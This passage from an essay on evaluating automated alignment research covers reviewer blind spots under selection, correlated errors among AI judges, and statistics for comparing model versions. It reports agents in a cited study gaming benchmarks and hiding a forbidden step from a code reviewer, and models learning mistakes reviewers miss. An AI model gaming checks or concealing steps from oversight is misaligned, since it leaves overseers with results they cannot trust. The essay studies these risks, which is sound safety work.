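The argument from training pressure has the best support. When outputs are selected by review, the mistakes that remain are necessarily ones the reviewer missed, and Li's results fit the idea that better systems make mistakes that are harder to see. AISI's debate proposal, which lets one debater overrule a small fraction of human answers, is meant to work despite such errors. But a higher share of hidden errors doesn't mean more errors in total. In the example with 100 candidates, selection turned a set that was 5% correct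 into one that was 50% correct. People writing for reviewers also select their research for approval, although Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI systems to be stronger.

There is less evidence that unfamiliar mistakes are harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it. But unfamiliar mistakes could also be easier to catch, because a reviewer is less likely to share an error that no person would make. Evaluators could settle this by mixing real AI mistakes with real human ones of similar severity and comparing the catch rates.

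Arguments that nobody can follow are mostly a problem for the future. They need not be a serious problem where a program can check them, as with formal proofs. Safety assessments have no such checker, so the worry is justified in their case.

AI systems make many of the same errors as one another. Kohli showed that nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. We don't yet know whether AI systems share errors more than human researchers do. More than 90% of the coastal hazard studies that Seeger and Minderhoud examined, all written by people, shared one mistaken starting point. Answering the question would require comparing human and AI teams on the same research questions.

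Shared errors matter most when someone combines many findings into one conclusion. Suppose ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before testing, passing all ten lowers that chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that lets a dangerous model pass every test, the chance of danger after ten passes is about 9%. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

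Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume of AI-made research will make such connections harder to spot and put reviewers under time pressure. Later experience corrects such mistakes in most sciences, but with a dangerous AI system the correction could come too late.

They propose tests that resemble methods from earlier sections. One team could hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another could try to find the errors with AI help. Researchers could also give AI systems finished projects that are too recent to be in their training data, then compare the systems' conclusions with the known results.

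### Automated researchers and well-measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also provides good evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each behavior, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing methods and trying to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks.

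The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw, even though such strong selection on an imperfect measure might have favored methods that did little beyond satisfying the benchmarks. The chosen methods worked on larger models too, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behavior in long conversations with an AI auditor.

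Much of the success came from the experiment's design. The agents could not see the test questions, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. When the researchers let the agents optimize for a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on those methods. They therefore relied on the auditor's conversations, which had played no part in the choice.

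The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison is less fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

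The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 attempts because the agents had cheated. They had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hidden a forbidden step from the reviewing program. The true share of cheating could be higher, particularly since the agents and the code reviewer were both Claude Opus 4.8 and may share blind spots.

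Chen and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Bowkis and colleagues. Chen's group chose these failures because benchmarks could measure success without open-ended human judgment. Together, the papers suggest that automated research is fairly safe where a good hidden test exists, and that its results deserve much less trust where human approval is the only test.

### Checking each new version

An evaluator should remeasure a judge's error rates on the outputs of each new version of a system. Many teams instead have the judge periodically re-score a fixed set of old outputs. As Li points out, this can show that the judge has changed, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the new system makes.

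To compare two versions, Li recommends drawing tasks at random and verifying both versions' outputs on each. Using the judge through prediction-powered inference can then slightly narrow the confidence interval. With 80 verified tasks, the average interval for the coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the judges and 14.2 with them.

Confirming a small improvement takes many verified tasks. Suppose the results of two versions differ on a quarter of all tasks, and one version is five percentage points better overall. An evaluator would need about 780 verified tasks for an 80% chance of detecting this, or about 610 with the help of a fairly informative judge. A team that can verify only 100 tasks should say that it can't tell such versions apart.

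Whatever is used to verify outputs also has to stay out of training. If a company rewards its model for passing a leap-year test, the model may learn to handle 29 February and nothing else about dates, and the test will no longer be a good indicator of its other date errors. Choosing between finished versions of a model by their results on a check has a similar but weaker effect. Developers can hardly ignore the errors they find, so a reasonable compromise is to use some checks to improve the system, reserve others to measure it, and replace a reserved check once it has influenced the system.

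Evaluators should sample outputs both before and after selection. People will use the selected outputs. In the example with 100 candidates, verifying the ten approved answers would show that half are wrong, while a random 20 of the original 100 would include only one convincing mistake on average. Sampling the original candidates is the only way to find right answers that the reviewer rejected. It also gives early warning during training. If approval keeps rising while verified accuracy stays flat, the model is probably learning to produce mistakes that the reviewer can't see.
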